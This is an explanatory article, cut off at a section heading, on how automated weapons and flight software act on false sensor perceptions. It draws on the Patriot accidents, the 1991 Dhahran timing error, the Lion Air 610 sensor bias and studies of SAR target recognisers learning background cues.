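# Automation bias and brittle sensors: how automated weapons act on false perceptions

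## How an automated weapon perceives and decides

An automated weapon uses sensors and software to do some or all of the work of finding, identifying and attacking a target. One that can select and attack a target without a person's input at that moment is usually called an "autonomous weapon system", and armed forces have had such weapons for decades. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives examples already in use: missiles such as the Israeli Harpy that home in on enemy radar emissions, the Brimstone anti-tank missile, and the LRASM, an American anti-ship missile that can pick a particular vessel out of a group. Newer products add autonomy for when the operator can no longer guide the weapon. Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that guide a drone onto its target after jamming has cut the pilot's radio link, and the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes the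 Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile whose software can lock on to a fixed target in an emergency without the operator. Most of what outsiders know about these newer products comes from the people selling them. Uncrewed "wingmen" such as Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, meant to carry out a range of tasks autonomously under the direction of a nearby human pilot, were still in development when Wood and colleagues wrote in February 2026.

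All of these weapons act on an internal report of what kind of object is present, where it is, and how it is moving. If the report is wrong and the software treats it as true, the weapon has a false perception and can attack the wrong thing even when every part works as designed.

The American air defence system Patriot is a useful example because the U.S. Army has released manuals for it and investigators have published findings on its accidents. Patriot entered service in the 1980s to shoot down aircraft. The Army later upgraded it to intercept ballistic missiles, which climb in a high arc and fall on their targets at great speed.

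### One radar contact, from echo to impact

A Patriot battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two operators sit at consoles. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the control station is the only part of the battery that is staffed during the air battle. The operators get all their information about the sky through the machine or over the radio.

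When an aircraft flies into the area the radar covers, the radio energy sent out by the radar reflects off it and returns as an echo. The delay of the echo gives the distance, and the direction of the beam gives the bearing and height. The radar then passes on a detection, which is a record that something reflected energy from that point at that moment.

The software receives a stream of these detections and joins those that seem to belong together into a track, a series that it treats as one moving object. The track has a speed, a heading and a rate of climb or descent, which no single echo could supply. The track is also a guess that the echoes came from one object. Stray radio energy can produce detections that happen to line up, and the software then creates a track where there is no object.

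The track goes to the control station's computer, which has to identify what the object is and whose it is. Patriot judges what the object is largely from the way it flies. To judge whose it is, Patriot uses IFF ("identification friend or foe"), in which the battery sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since the transponder may be broken. Yet the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) records that Patriot's software counted the lack of a reply among the signs of a hostile missile. Identification ends with one of six labels listed in the 1987 manual: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. None of them shows how close the match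 was, so a track labelled "hostile" may have fitted the description of a missile closely or only just.

A decision rule then ranks the labelled tracks by priority and checks whether the conditions for an engagement (the use of a weapon against a particular target) are met. Depending on the system's setting, it outputs either a launch order or a proposal to the operator.

The launcher receives the order by radio or fibre-optic cable and starts an automatic countdown, during which it loads guidance data into the missile's memory. The data include the missile's destination but not the reasons for choosing it.

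After launch, the radar picks up the missile and the control computer steers it towards the target. The U.S. Army manual *Patriot Air Defense System*, which predates the PAC-3 missile, describes how the older missiles close in on the target. The radar illuminates the target, the missile receives the reflected energy and relays its measurements to the ground, and the control computer sends back corrections. This improves accuracy because the missile is closer to the target than the radar is. The PAC-3 instead carries its own radar seeker and destroys its target by hitting it.

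A weapon's seeker senses the target area again from close up, but it may not correct an earlier mistake. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes one of the two 2003 shootdowns of friendly aircraft that Hawley examined as an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. Hawley believes that radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, that the battery fired at it, and that the PAC-3's seeker found a Navy F-18 where the missile should have been. If he is right, the seeker worked, because its task was to find an object in the expected region and the F-18 was there.

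The manuals are old and the Army has upgraded the software several times since, but the order of the steps has stayed the same. The U.S. Army's air defence manual of December 2020 still describes the process as building an air picture, classifying and identifying the tracks, evaluating the threat and controlling the engagement.

### False alarms and missed targets

An automated weapon can make two kinds of identification error. In a false positive, it treats something as a target that is not one, such as a friendly jet or a civilian truck. In a false negative, it fails to recognise a real target, such as an incoming missile, which then gets through. Loosening the conditions for classifying an object as hostile reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and tightening them does the reverse. To reduce both, designers need better evidence about the object.

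How many false positives a weapon produces also depends on what is in the sky. In the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to stop and 41,000 aircraft sorties, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Software that caught all nine missiles and mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. At one mistake in 1,000 sorties, it would raise 41 false alarms and still only nine real ones. These error rates are invented for illustration because the real ones are not public, but the arithmetic applies to any weapon that observes far more friends than enemies. Each sortie can also be misidentified more than once. McCarthy (2013), in *A System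 Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, notes that with more than 60 Patriot units in the region, there were millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft.

### What the human can stop

People who write about automated weapons classify them by how much control a person has over each engagement. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only if a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires unless a person vetoes it in time. With the human out of the loop, nobody can approve or veto the engagement.

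Patriot can work in two of these ways, and a switch moves it between them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the shot. In automatic mode, the system selects and engages targets itself while the operators watch and can override it. If the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode but launches a missile in automatic mode, although Hawley notes that the operator can still abort the missile in flight. A drone with a last-mile module has its operator in the loop until the jamming starts, and out of it afterwards.

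The Army now matches the mode to the target. Under its current practice, as Brookings describes it, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, where a person decides whether and when to fire. They typically use automatic mode for ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles (which home on a radar's emissions), because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to work through each step. People therefore have the least control when the machine must act fastest. The mode also depends on how the software classifies the target, so an aircraft wrongly labelled a missile is treated as one.

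These categories describe only what a person is able to do, so an operator who approves every proposal is still formally in the loop, despite adding nothing to it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, makes this a realistic worry.

### Written rules and learned recognisers

The software that assigns a class such as "missile" or "truck" is the target recogniser, and engineers can build one in two ways.

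Designers can write the rules by hand. A rule for an anti-radiation missile might require a certain speed, a certain angle of descent and no reply to IFF. Anyone with access can read such a rule and dispute it, as British investigators did after a Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado in 2003. The Ministry of Defence found that the criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and that the Tornado met them as it began its descent to its base. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The board could identify the fault precisely and the fix was obvious, but a narrower rule would miss a missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

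Developers can instead let the software learn from examples. In supervised learning, the usual method for recognising objects in images, they collect pictures or radar returns, label each one correctly, and run a program that adjusts the numbers inside the recogniser until its outputs match the labels. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes the common way to check the result, which is to split the collected data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This test shows how well the recogniser handles new examples from the same collection, so if none of the data was recorded in snow, the test can't show how well the recogniser works in snow.

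Developers use learned recognisers for objects that they cannot describe with written rules. An engineer can express the physics of a ballistic missile's path in a few conditions, but nobody can write down what makes a half-hidden tank look like a tank from every angle. When a learned recogniser makes a mistake, an investigator cannot trace it to a readable rule, such as one that allows too wide a range of descent angles, because the recogniser is a very large set of numbers. To fix the mistake, developers gather more examples, retrain the recogniser, and test it again for mistakes that the retraining may have introduced.

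Wood and colleagues describe a general move from hand-written rules to training on data in software that advises commanders. There is less public evidence of this move in weapons themselves. One example is the Cheongeom, whose maker advertises training on more than 800,000 frames of target images. Wood and colleagues object that this would amount to less than ten hours of footage at cinema speed. The comparison is a bit unfair, as they partly concede, because carefully chosen still frames can be far more varied than a film of the same length. A better objection is that a frame count doesn't show which vehicles, seasons and backgrounds the frames contain.

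Both kinds of recogniser can be brittle. Hawley uses the word for a machine's "inability to handle unusual or ambiguous tactical situations reliably". His example is Patriot's automatic mode. One of the contractor's engineers told him that its logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, nearly everything on the radar at that height would be a target, and the tolerance for risk was very high. Patriot works lower down, in crowded and ambiguous airspace. Software that suited Safeguard was brittle in Patriot, so brittleness depends on where software runs as well as on how well it is written. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

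### Four sources of a false perception

The first is a faulty sensor. A radar that has drifted out of calibration, or a camera that is misaligned by a few degrees, gives wrong measurements, and even a perfect recogniser would reach a wrong answer from them. Someone has to repair or recalibrate the sensor.

Bad training data introduces errors long before the battle. The sensor measures correctly, but the recogniser has learned from wrong labels or from an unbalanced collection, such as one in which every truck with a tarpaulin happened to be military. Recalibrating the camera would not correct these errors. They are specific to learned recognisers, although hand-written rules can fail in a similar way if their criteria rest on the wrong list of threats.

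A good sensor and a recogniser trained on sound data can still fail when conditions are no longer those the designers prepared for. Colijn and Podar give the example of armies that change their uniforms during a long conflict. Their paper contains no measurements, so it shows how this could happen but not how often it does.

In deliberate deception, an opponent controls what the sensor receives, such as by placing a dummy tank in a field or sending false echoes back to a radar. Patriot's designers expected interference of this general kind, and the 1987 manual describes a radar that automatically changes its pulses to counter enemy jamming. Deception differs from the other three because the opponent looks for the weakness. An opponent who finds a flaw that would appear by accident once in a million encounters can exploit it every day.

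Some real cases fit more than one category. The interference behind the false track of 2003 could count as a sensor fault or as an unfamiliar condition, depending on whether you think a radar should reject such signals. The distinction still matters to whoever has to fix the weapon, because each source needs a different repair.

### Why a malfunctioning weapon shows no fault

Patriot monitors its own equipment and communications. A status monitor checks the radar's subsystems at intervals, and the computer shuts down the transmitter after a major failure. A built-in test checks the missile at each stage of the countdown, and a defect in the arming sequence prevents ignition. A green light on the communications panel shows the operator that the receiving stations are acknowledging at least 90 percent of the messages.

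All of these checks concern the condition of the equipment, and none of them tests whether the system has labeled the object in the sky correctly. The green light shows that messages are arriving, even if they describe a missile that does not exist. The radar and link can be working and the interceptor ready while the whole system is aimed at the wrong object.

McCarthy's thesis places this within a wider theory of accidents by his supervisor at MIT, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. She argues that serious accidents in complex systems can happen even when no part has broken, because components that each meet their specification interact in an unsafe way, whereas older methods of analysis look for the part that broke. In most such accidents, she argues, the controller's model of the situation no longer matches the situation itself. Patriot's software fit this description in 2003. The Tornado's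 track met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the software classified it as one, as its programmers had specified.

The Tornado case is an imperfect example because something probably did break. The British board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power supply failure, and found that some failures of this kind might not show in the cockpit. The aircrew had checked their switches and had no reason to think that their aircraft was failing to identify itself as friendly. Because the transponder was broken, the Patriot battery received no reply, which was a valid input to its classification rule. Patriot's status monitor could not detect a fault aboard the aircraft.

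## Sensors that are miscalibrated or drift

A sensor can pass every check of its electronics and still give a wrong value. Engineers usually treat a measurement as a sum of three parts:

reading = true value + bias + noise

Noise is error that changes at random from one reading to the next and averages out to zero over many readings, while bias is error that stays the same or changes so slowly that it looks constant over any short period. A bathroom scale that shows two kilograms with nobody on it has a bias of two kilograms. Calibration removes bias by adjusting the sensor so that its readings match the true quantity. A sensor drifts when its bias grows over time.

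The standard remedy for noise is to take many readings and average them. Suppose a sensor measures an unchanging quantity n times. Write x for the true value, b for the bias and e₁ to eₙ for the noise in each reading. Then:

average = x + b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n

Variance measures how widely random values spread. If the n noise terms are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. Averaging a hundred readings therefore cuts the variance to a hundredth and the typical random error to a tenth. Averaging does not change the bias b, so the expected squared error of the average is b² + σ²/n, which cannot fall below b² however many readings are taken.

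If a rangefinder reads 50 metres too far and has random errors of about 10 metres (invented figures), a single reading is typically wrong by 51 metres and the average of a hundred by 50, so averaging barely reduces the error. But the averages vary by only about a metre, and anyone who judged the instrument by its steadiness would think it accurate to a metre. The spread of the readings depends only on the noise. Finding the bias requires comparing the readings with a known distance, or with those of another instrument that doesn't share the fault.

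A bias in angle causes a larger error in position as distance grows. A camera mounted one degree off places an object about 17 metres to one side of its true position at a distance of one kilometre, and about 87 metres at five kilometres. A weapon that relied on this camera alone would consistently aim at the wrong spot.

Subtracting one measurement from another can remove a bias they share, even if its size is unknown. If a sensor measures two positions with the same bias, the calculated distance between them is still correct. In 1991, subtraction failed to protect the Patriot missile system from a small timing error, though it should have.

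### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a U.S. Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. Six Patriot batteries protected the airfields and seaports there, but Alpha Battery, the one responsible for the air base, did not fire at the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, traced the failure to the way the battery's control computer handled time.

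Patriot tracks a missile by predicting where it will be next. The system uses the object's velocity and the time of the last radar detection to calculate a region of the sky to search, called the range gate. It processes only what it detects inside the gate, and it treats an object that appears there as a confirmed Scud.

Patriot's clock counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To use the count in a prediction, the software had to convert it to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, the digits of 0.1 (0.000110011001100…) go on forever, as those of one third do in decimal. The computer did its arithmetic in 24-bit registers, so it had to cut the digits off. Skeel calculated in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992) that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is about one part in a million too small.

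Converted times therefore fell behind by about a millionth of a second for every second the computer had been running. After 8 hours (28,800 seconds), the error was 28,800 × 2⁻²⁰, or 0.0275 seconds. After 100 hours it was 0.3433 seconds. The clock itself kept good time, but the error affected software that used the converted times just as a drifting clock would have.

GAO lists how far the error moved the range gate away from the target:

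| Hours of continuous running | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

GAO's figures for the shift in metres don't quite match its figure for the Scud's speed. Dividing each shift by its timing error gives a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but GAO puts the Scud's speed at Mach 5, or 3,750 miles per hour, which is about 1,680 metres per second. At that speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. GAO does not explain the difference.

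Data from Israeli Patriot batteries showed that the radar's range gate had shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours of running. Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, said that the system would not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. Since the shift grows in proportion to running time, it would reach 50 percent after about 20 hours, and Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

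### Why a third of a second mattered

Skeel noticed a flaw in this explanation. Tracking a missile depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on how long the computer has been running. If both pulse times are too small by one part in a million, so is the interval between them. For pulses one second apart, the error would be about a microsecond, in which a Scud travels less than two millimetres.

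His answer is that programmers had only half repaired the problem. The original software was about 20 years old, and the Army had it modified several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles. One of the changes added a routine that converted clock time more accurately. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, but the programmers did not insert it at every one. The software could then subtract a time converted the old way from a time converted the new way. Write T₁ and T₂ for the true times of the two pulses and ε for 2⁻²⁰:

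both converted the old way: T₂(1 − ε) − T₁(1 − ε) = (T₂ − T₁)(1 − ε)

one converted each way: T₂ − T₁(1 − ε) = (T₂ − T₁) + εT₁

The error is about a millionth of a short interval in the first line, but about a millionth of the whole time since start-up in the second, which after 100 hours is 0.3433 seconds. Making one conversion more accurate had therefore made the result of the subtraction much less accurate. The software overestimated the elapsed time by a third of a second and looked for the Scud too far along its path.

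GAO doesn't mention the unfinished change and Skeel doesn't name his informants, so this part is less well documented than the rest. It is convincing because it explains both the size of the error and its growth with running time, which the rounding error alone does not.

Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, argues that the software did not need to use the time since start-up. It could have counted from the beginning of the current radar scan, for example, which would have kept both the numbers and the rounding error small. On his analysis, either a better choice of time or a better way of representing it would have been enough to avoid the problem.

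### How the fault stayed hidden

The Army had designed Patriot to operate in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and to move after a few hours to avoid detection. Used that way, the system gave the timing error little time to build up, and the error would have mattered less against slower targets. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, the batteries generally stayed in one place and defended it against targets more than twice as fast.

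Patriot had no built-in data recorder. Portable recorders were available, but U.S. commanders decided not to use them because they feared the recorders could shut the system down unexpectedly. The choice was understandable for people expecting missile attacks, but it meant that their batteries collected no detailed record of the range gate's position and the Scud's, which must be compared to reveal a bias.

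Israeli commanders did use recorders, and the Patriot Project Office received their data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Army officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed other crews did not run their systems for 8 hours or more at a time. They still confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February.

On 21 February the office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it did not say how many hours were too long. Officials had not used the Israeli data to work out when the system would stop tracking, although this required only one division, and they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for that to happen. A crew whose battery had been on for four days could not tell from the message that it was already far past the limit. Restarting the computer would have reset the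 clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud attack.

### One error, two possible outcomes

The fault at Dhahran caused a missed target rather than an attack on the wrong one. Ladkin's analysis describes a badly aimed interceptor, but according to GAO the battery never engaged the Scud.

The same kind of error can also cause a wrong attack. A misplaced range gate excludes the real missile and covers the wrong part of the sky. If another object happened to be there, the software could treat it as confirmation of the missile, because the rule that discards a Scud outside the gate also accepts an object inside it. There is no evidence that this happened at Dhahran.

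The direction of a sensor's bias can also affect whether a weapon misses a threat or attacks the wrong target. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a weapon treats anything descending more steeply than 30 degrees as a missile. If its sensor reads 5 degrees too low, the weapon will let through a missile descending at 33 degrees, and if the sensor reads 5 degrees too high, the weapon will treat an airliner descending at 27 degrees as a missile. In the false missile track of April 2003, Patriot erred in this second direction. Changing the threshold would compensate for the bias only if somebody knew its size and direction.

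### Lion Air flight 610

The best-documented case of software acting on a badly calibrated sensor involves an airliner, not a weapon. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, published its findings in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019).

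The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The 737 MAX has one such sensor on each side of its nose. Each has a vane that turns with the airflow and two resolvers, which separately convert the vane's angle into an electrical signal. One resolver sends its signal to the stall warning computer, and the other to the unit that calculates airspeed and altitude. That unit passes the angle on to the flight control computer.

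In the days before the crash, the captain's airspeed and altitude displays failed on several flights, and an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. Investigators later found a break in the wiring of one of the old sensor's resolvers, which stopped it from working below about 60°C. When the old sensor failed, the aircraft's computers rejected its signal, showed warning flags in place of the speed and altitude, and stored fault messages. The replacement was less safe in this respect, because its signal was continuous and plausible even though it differed from the right-hand sensor's by about 21 degrees. The flight recorder shows no angle-of-attack fault on the left side during the two flights the aircraft made with the replacement.

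#### How the bias got in

Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, had repaired the replacement sensor in 2017 and recorded satisfactory results in all the required tests. Investigators who visited the company found that it used an angle-measuring instrument with a switch for "relative" mode, which subtracts a fixed offset from every angle displayed. They took a similar sensor, introduced an offset of 25 degrees, and followed the calibration procedure with the switch in the relative position. Both resolvers were then biased by 25 degrees over the vane's whole range, but the sensor still passed its final tests. The sensor's manufacturer repeated the demonstration and got the same result.

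This shows only that the error could have happened this way. Searchers never identified any piece of the accident sensor in the wreckage, and the KNKT calls this only a possibility. The demonstration is still important because the technician had used the same wrongly set instrument to calibrate the sensor and to test it, so the test could show only that the sensor agreed with the instrument. The two resolvers also agreed with each other, although both were wrong. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail together.

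#### The missed check

The aircraft's maintenance manual requires engineers to test a new sensor after installing it. Denpasar did not have the recommended test fixture, so the engineer used the alternative method of moving the vane to its upper stop, centre and lower stop and reading the angle from the stall warning computer each time. He did not write the readings down. He later gave investigators photographs, but one showed a time before the spare sensor had arrived, and the pictures of the computer came from a different aircraft. Without recorded readings, nobody can establish whether he skipped the test, misread the display or accepted a bad value. He also ran the aircraft's built-in test, which showed "No Current Faults".

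Boeing and American investigators then tested whether the alternative method could have caught the error by fitting a sensor with a bias of about 33 degrees to another 737 MAX. At the centre position, where the manual allows 5 degrees either way from zero, the computer showed −31.9 degrees. At the upper stop it showed 67.6 degrees instead of 100, and at the lower stop it rejected the sensor as invalid. They did not test a bias of 21 degrees, which is still four times the tolerance. The method worked because the mechanical stops gave the engineer true angles to compare with the readings.

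#### Software that trusted one sensor

The left sensor sent its readings to new flight control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle of attack became too large while the pilots were flying manually with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two flight control computers, but only one ran MCAS on any flight, and it took the angle from the sensor on its own side. In simulator sessions after the crash, investigators put the bias on the right sensor while the left computer ran MCAS, and they expected no false activations.

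At one point in the flight, the left sensor gave an angle of 18 degrees nose up while the right one gave 3 degrees nose down. MCAS used only the left sensor and commanded the nose down. The pilots could stop it with the trim switches on their control columns, which moved the stabiliser back. But five seconds after their last input, MCAS checked the angle again and pushed the nose down once more if the reading was still too high. Boeing's designers had assumed that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft completely to its neutral setting.

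This design would have handled noise much better than bias. After a false reading caused by noise, the next reading would probably have been normal, and MCAS would have stopped. With a constant bias of 21 degrees, each new check repeated the same mistake. The flight recorder shows at least 26 automatic nose-down commands after the pilots had retracted the flaps, and at least 34 nose-up commands from the pilots. Near the end, the captain handed control to the first officer, and the pilots' corrections became shorter than the automatic movements. The nose-down setting accumulated until they could no longer hold the aircraft up. A weapon that checks a target again before firing has the same weakness if it uses the same biased sensor, because the extra checks add no independent evidence about the bias.

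The false angle also affected the airspeed and altitude readings, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to calculate them. Soon after take-off, the captain's display showed an altitude of 340 feet and the first officer's showed 570. On the previous evening's flight, the crew had seen the same disagreement and regained control by switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. Their captain reported the speed and altitude disagreements, but not the stall warning or the use of the cutout switches. An engineer in Jakarta therefore flushed the air-pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft. The KNKT found that the troubleshooting procedures for the reported problems did not include a test of the angle-of-attack value.

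Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to display an alert when the two sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. A software error made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About a fifth of airlines had bought the indicator, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to fix it in a 2020 update. The crews therefore received no alert on either flight, although the flight recorder stored a 21-degree difference throughout both. The KNKT concluded that the missing alert contributed to the engineers' failure to find the fault, since the procedure for that alert requires checking the angle itself.

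The sensor was one of several causes. Euronews (2019) summarises the official finding as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, and the previous crew landed safely with the same sensor bias. After the crash, Boeing redesigned how the angle-of-attack sensors work with MCAS, according to Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*. Comparing the left and right sensors would have exposed the error on flight 610, and designers can go further by having three or more sensors vote. Comparing the two resolvers inside the left sensor would probably have found nothing if they had acquired their bias in the way the investigators demonstrated.

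## What a target recogniser learns from its training data

A target recogniser can give the wrong answer even when its sensor measurements are accurate, because its answers also depend on the examples its developers trained it on.

Write x for the sensor data in one example, such as a picture, and y for its label. The recogniser f turns x into a score for each class, using its adjustable numbers θ. A loss function ℓ compares the scores with the label, and its value rises the more they favour a wrong class. Supervised training changes θ in small steps to reduce the average loss over all n examples:

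average loss = [ℓ(f(x₁, θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ, θ), yₙ)]/n

Nothing in this formula refers to tanks or trucks, so any pattern that helps predict the labels lowers the loss, whether it belongs to the vehicle or to the field behind it. A wrong label counts as much as a right one. Standard loss functions also give every example equal weight, as *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) notes for driverless cars. A rare condition therefore has little effect on training, however dangerous a mistake in it would be.

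Developers need large collections of labelled images. By 2020 the U.S. Army had labelled over 3.5 million images to teach software to identify vehicles, according to Breaking Defense (2020). One hard distinction is between an ordinary Toyota pickup and a "technical", the same truck with a heavy machine gun in the back.

### Wrong labels

Suppose tired labellers mark one ordinary pickup in ten as a technical, and nothing in the pictures predicts which ones. These mistakes act like sensor noise. With enough examples, the recogniser will still class most ordinary pickups correctly, though with lower confidence scores.

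Consistent labelling mistakes bias the recogniser. If the labellers take every roof rack for a gun mount, they will label pickups with roof racks "technical", and the recogniser will learn to class them as armed. Adding more pictures with the same mistake will not help. The usual test won't reveal the problem if the same people labelled the test pictures. If 5 percent of the test labels are wrong in this way, a perfect recogniser scores 95 percent and one that copies the labellers' mistake scores 100. The repair company in the Lion Air case may have had the same problem with its angle-measuring instrument.

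### Missing conditions

At an event covered in Breaking Defense's *Industry Starts Work On Weapons That Can See; Autonomy Comes Next*, Patrick Biltgen of the contractor Perspecta pointed out that recognisers tend to learn only how objects look in ideal conditions. Many developers also discard unusual examples as outliers, although Biltgen expected a war to produce plenty of unusual sights. At the same event, an executive of the sensor company FLIR spoke of software that could tell armed people from unarmed ones. In his demonstration video, a tree was briefly marked with the same kind of box as a person walking nearby.

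A recogniser with a fixed list of classes has to pick one of them, even for an object not on the list. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many driving datasets, so a recogniser would generally class their riders as pedestrians. Similarly, a military recogniser that was not trained on a certain civilian lorry may class it as a missile launcher because that is the closest match on its list.

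Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later in satellite pictures, repeatedly encountered conditions missing from its training data. The general in charge said that year that each new location was a little different, with more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals. IBTimes UK quotes him as saying that his team therefore had to refine the algorithm in the first five days of a deployment.

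When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's recognisers were not adapted to the country, snow or tanks. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the programme, describes how staff gathered new satellite pictures and had contractors retrain the software overnight. They could do this because Maven's output went to analysts at a headquarters, who could see that it was poor. When a weapon first encounters snow in flight, people have no such chance to notice the errors and retrain the software.

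### Cues that accompany the target

In a famous story, researchers trained a network to spot tanks in photographs. It seemed to work perfectly until somebody noticed that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. Nobody has produced a report of the original experiment. The AI Incident Database, which catalogues failures of AI systems, calls the story "potentially apocryphal" in *Incident 29* and quotes a writer who collected many conflicting variants of it.

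Radar researchers have properly documented the same kind of failure. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines radar echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite into a picture of the ground, by day or night and in any weather. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested a modern network on two public collections of SAR pictures. MSTAR, from the late 1990s, shows ten types of military vehicle and has been the field's main benchmark for over 25 years. ATRNet-STAR is newer and shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of landscape.

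Shaya trained separate networks on whole pictures, on pictures with a blank square over the vehicle, and on only the square containing the vehicle. Shaya then tested how well each network identified the vehicle in new pictures prepared the same way.

| Collection | Whole picture | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |

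With the vehicle removed from the MSTAR pictures, only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground remained around the edge, yet the network still identified the vehicle nearly three times out of four. A smaller blank square gave almost the same result (74.9 percent), so the useful information was spread across the ground rather than concentrated beside the vehicle. On ATRNet-STAR, where vehicles are not always in the centre, Shaya also trained a network on the position of the blank square alone. It scored 5.2 percent, so position could not explain much.

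These scores show that the background contains enough information to identify the vehicle. They don't prove that a network trained on whole pictures uses that information, because the networks in the third column were trained on pictures without vehicles. An earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya reviews, gives better evidence. When they removed the ground from the test pictures, the accuracy of a network already trained on MSTAR fell from 98 to 33 percent. Hiding the vehicle instead reduced it to 27 percent. Some of both losses may come from the blanking itself, because the network wasn't trained on blanked pictures.

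Testing in a new landscape avoids that difficulty. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested them on factory, urban and woodland scenes. A network given the whole picture was 96.8 percent accurate in the training landscapes and 22.8 percent accurate in the new ones. A network trained and tested on the vehicle alone reached 30.8 percent in the new landscapes, so the background had caused some of the first network's errors.

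But the background explains only part of the fall, because accuracy also dropped a long way, from 94.7 percent, for the vehicle-only network, whose images had no background. The starting figures probably overstate accuracy, because they come from held-out pictures of the same landscapes, and pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical.

Pretraining on more radar data did not help. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 SAR pictures. It matched the first network on whole pictures but scored 4 to 6 points higher with the vehicle removed, which suggests that it relied more on the background.

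The MSTAR result agrees with work going back to 2004, but the ATRNet-STAR experiments are new and come from a single author. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) traces the MSTAR problem to the texture of the ground and each vehicle's brightness against it, both of which happen to correlate with the vehicle's class. To counter this, developers can cut the target out of its surroundings or vary the surroundings during training. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) objects that some of these methods assume every target has a fixed, known size, which an enemy's vehicles may not have.

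### Synthetic images

Developers who lack pictures of a rare vehicle can generate them from a computer model. Shaya suggests doing this to fill gaps in radar collections, but warns that simulated and measured radar pictures still differ. For example, a simulator might draw edges too sharply or leave out mud, and a recogniser trained on its output may miss the real vehicle.

Mixing real and synthetic pictures can create a new false cue. If developers use synthetic pictures only for enemy launchers and real ones for everything else, the recogniser can lower its loss by learning that a synthetic texture means "launcher". It would do very well on a test with the same mixture. In the field, where no object has the synthetic texture, it would tend to miss real launchers.

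### Distribution shift

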